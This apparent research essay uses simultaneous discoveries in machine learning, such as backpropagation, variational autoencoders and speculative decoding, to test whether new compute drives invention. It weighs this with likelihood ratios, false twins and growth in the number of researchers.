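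Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis described backpropagation, and by 1987 at least six other people had arrived at some version of it: Werbos, Speelpenning, Parker, LeCun, Rumelhart and Griewank. If all six were independent, that is about 0.35 rediscoveries a year. At that rate, if everyone who might have rediscovered the method had learned of it within a year, there would have been a 70% chance that nobody else rediscovered it.

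The length of a list of discoverers is therefore a poor measure of how ready a field was. We should at least divide the number of discoverers by the number of years for which the idea was available but little known. Even then, the average doesn't show changes in the rate, since most of the six discoverers came after 1980, when more people were interested in neural networks.

### How a count becomes too low

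An old precursor can make a later cluster of discoveries look like repetition. If we date speculative decoding to the blockwise method of 2018, the papers of 2022 and 2023 become improvements to a known idea and no longer count as a simultaneous discovery. But two teams still found the same acceptance rule within about two months, and that coincidence needs an explanation whether or not the rest of the method was new. Likewise, Linnainmaa's thesis proves that backpropagation was possible in 1970, but it does not explain why three groups published versions in 1985 and 1986.

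Fast spread also hides multiples, because it stops other people from finishing. If rivals would independently complete an idea at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 39%. If news reaches all of them after a month and they stop, the chance falls to 4%. Huang suggests this partly explains the lack of twins at ICLR, because machine learning researchers share drafts online months before a conference, and someone who might have made the same discovery reads about it and cites it instead. By contrast, 80% of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed rarely or never circulate results before publication.

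Clancy describes a study that gives some evidence of how strong this effect is. When the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it had granted a patent, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%. Most of the overlap must have had other causes, such as inventors not searching the records or hoping the office would accept a slightly different claim.

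After 1914, scientists on the two sides of the First World War had much less access to each other's journals, and the titles of their papers grew less alike each year until the end of the war. If news were the main thing that prevented duplicate work, there should have been more duplication. Mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States also developed different specialities during the Cold War, and one American received Soviet help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Isolation removes both the news that stops rivals from duplicating work and the shared knowledge that would have led them to the same idea. On this evidence, the loss of shared knowledge had the larger effect.

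### How much evidence a twin provides

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two explanations. Suppose the first explanation is that the ingredients of an idea have just become available, so rivals reach it at a rate of 0.5 a year. The alternative is that nothing unusual has happened and rivals arrive at 0.025 a year, in line with the estimates of 2 to 3%. If they arrive at random, the likelihood ratio for a twin within a year is

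$$\frac{1-e^{-0.5}}{1-e^{-0.025}} \approx \frac{39\%}{2.5\%} \approx 16$$

Someone who had given the first explanation a 20% chance should raise it to 80% after seeing such a twin.

But apparent twins can arise in other ways. Let s be the chance that an idea with no independent rival still seems to have one, because somebody has mixed up the dates or because the second group knew about the first. With rivals arriving at rate r, the chance of an apparent twin is then

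$$1-e^{-r}+s\,e^{-r}$$

| Chance of a false twin (s) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the ingredients had just arrived, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 80% |
| 2% | 9.2 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 31% |

When s is 2%, false twins are almost as common as true ones among ordinary ideas, much like the 30 dependent and 34 independent papers in physics. After a famous announcement, s may be close to 100%, because somebody is almost certain to try to reproduce the result, and the ratio is then close to 1. The few months between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore almost no evidence about whether the ingredients had just become available.

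A wrong date can even reverse the evidence. If the first rival appears exactly t years after the original discovery, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-0.5t}}{0.025\,e^{-0.025t}} = 20\,e^{-0.475t}$$

With a four-year gap, the ratio is about 3 to 1, which still modestly supports the first explanation. With a twelve-year gap, it is about 1 to 15, because rivals arriving at a rate of 0.5 a year should have appeared long before then. A historian who compares the wrong documents and mistakes a twelve-year gap for a one-year gap will therefore count strong evidence against the first explanation as strong evidence for it.

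The calculation also assumes that we chose the idea without knowing whether it had a twin. Among 40 ordinary ideas, each with a 2.5% chance of having a twin, we can expect to find one that does. If we cite only that idea, readers will see a ratio of 16 even though the example provides no evidence.

### The cases recounted

For every case in the table, the two events must be of the same kind, and neither group should have learned the idea from the other.

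| Case | Twin in first writing? | Twin in demonstration at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Borderline: Linnainmaa in 1970 and Ostrowski in 1971, though Ostrowski had used the method since about 1965 | None known |
| Convolutional networks, digits | None known | None known |
| Convolutional networks, photographs | Same first writing as for digits | Close: traffic signs in 2011 and AlexNet in 2012, but AlexNet's paper cites the earlier group |
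| Mixture of experts | None known | None known |
| Variational autoencoders | Yes, 2013 and 2014 | Yes, in the same two papers |
| Transformer | None known, though several groups were working on the same problem | None known |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, 2022 and 2023 | Yes, in the same two papers |
| Reasoning models | None in 2022; two recipes in January 2025, both after o1 | No: DeepSeek and Moonshot AI followed OpenAI's announcement |

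Only variational autoencoders and speculative decoding are clear twins. This holds both for when they were written down and for when they were shown to work, because each paper described its method and tested it.

A looser count that took whichever events lie closest together and ignored what each group knew would add backpropagation (published in 1985 and 1986), photographs and reasoning models to the two clear twins, making five cases out of eight. Dating every idea from its oldest precursor would rule out both clear twins, because the random step in variational autoencoders was in print by 1964 and most of speculative decoding by 2018. That would leave at most one twin, Kelley's and Bryson's work on flight paths and allocation problems in 1960 and 1961, if they worked independently.

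Adoption dates cannot add evidence about compute. Many groups adopt a successful method within a few years of each other because they are all responding to the same public results, so every case looks like a cluster when dated by adoption.

Two out of eight can't be used as a base rate because all the cases are famous and two were included because they are twins. For the same reason, those two should not be given the full ratio of 16. The strict rule also excludes photographs, the best example for claim B (that researchers need compute to tell good ideas from bad).

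That exclusion may be too strict. A group that has read about another's success still needs the hardware to run its own test, so some dependence is compatible with claim B. But the earlier success could also explain the timing, and the dates alone are not enough to separate its effect from that of affordable graphics chips becoming available.

### Shared causes other than compute

A well-documented twin is evidence that two groups had something in common. The ratio of 16 compares any shared cause with no shared cause. If new compute and a new dataset would each bring rivals at a rate of 0.5 a year, a twin is equally likely under both explanations. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, and more twins of the same kind will not change it.

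Many other factors could lead several people to the same invention at about the same time. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* includes changes in market demand and new or cheaper starting materials. Compute resembles a cheaper material, but so do free software and public data. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds pressing problems. Steel corrosion was so costly that seven men in four countries, unknown to one another, discovered stainless steel. In 2020, INSEAD Knowledge counted more than 150 teams searching for a Covid-19 vaccine.

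Growth in the number of researchers is especially hard to separate from growth in compute as an explanation, because both have risen quickly at the same time. *Position* (2024), a paper that argues for publishing negative results in machine learning, cites an estimate that the number of papers per month doubles about every 23 months. It also criticises how people, even in specialised areas, end up working on the same problems and discovering similar methods.

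At that rate, output grows almost ninefold in six years. Suppose that rivals reach a typical idea at a rate of 0.05 a year, and that this rate rises in proportion to the number of papers. After six years, this rate would be about 0.44 a year, and the chance of a twin within a year would have risen from 5% to 35% with no change in compute per researcher. The increase would be smaller if new researchers spread out over new problems, but *Position* gives reasons to think that many of them do not.

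We need evidence beyond the dates to single out compute as the cause, such as a group that had the same papers, data and software but older machines, and failed or did not try. Neither of the two clear twin discoveries provides this evidence. Variational autoencoders did not need new machines, and the two speculative decoding teams had the same parent company as well as the same problem of slow models.
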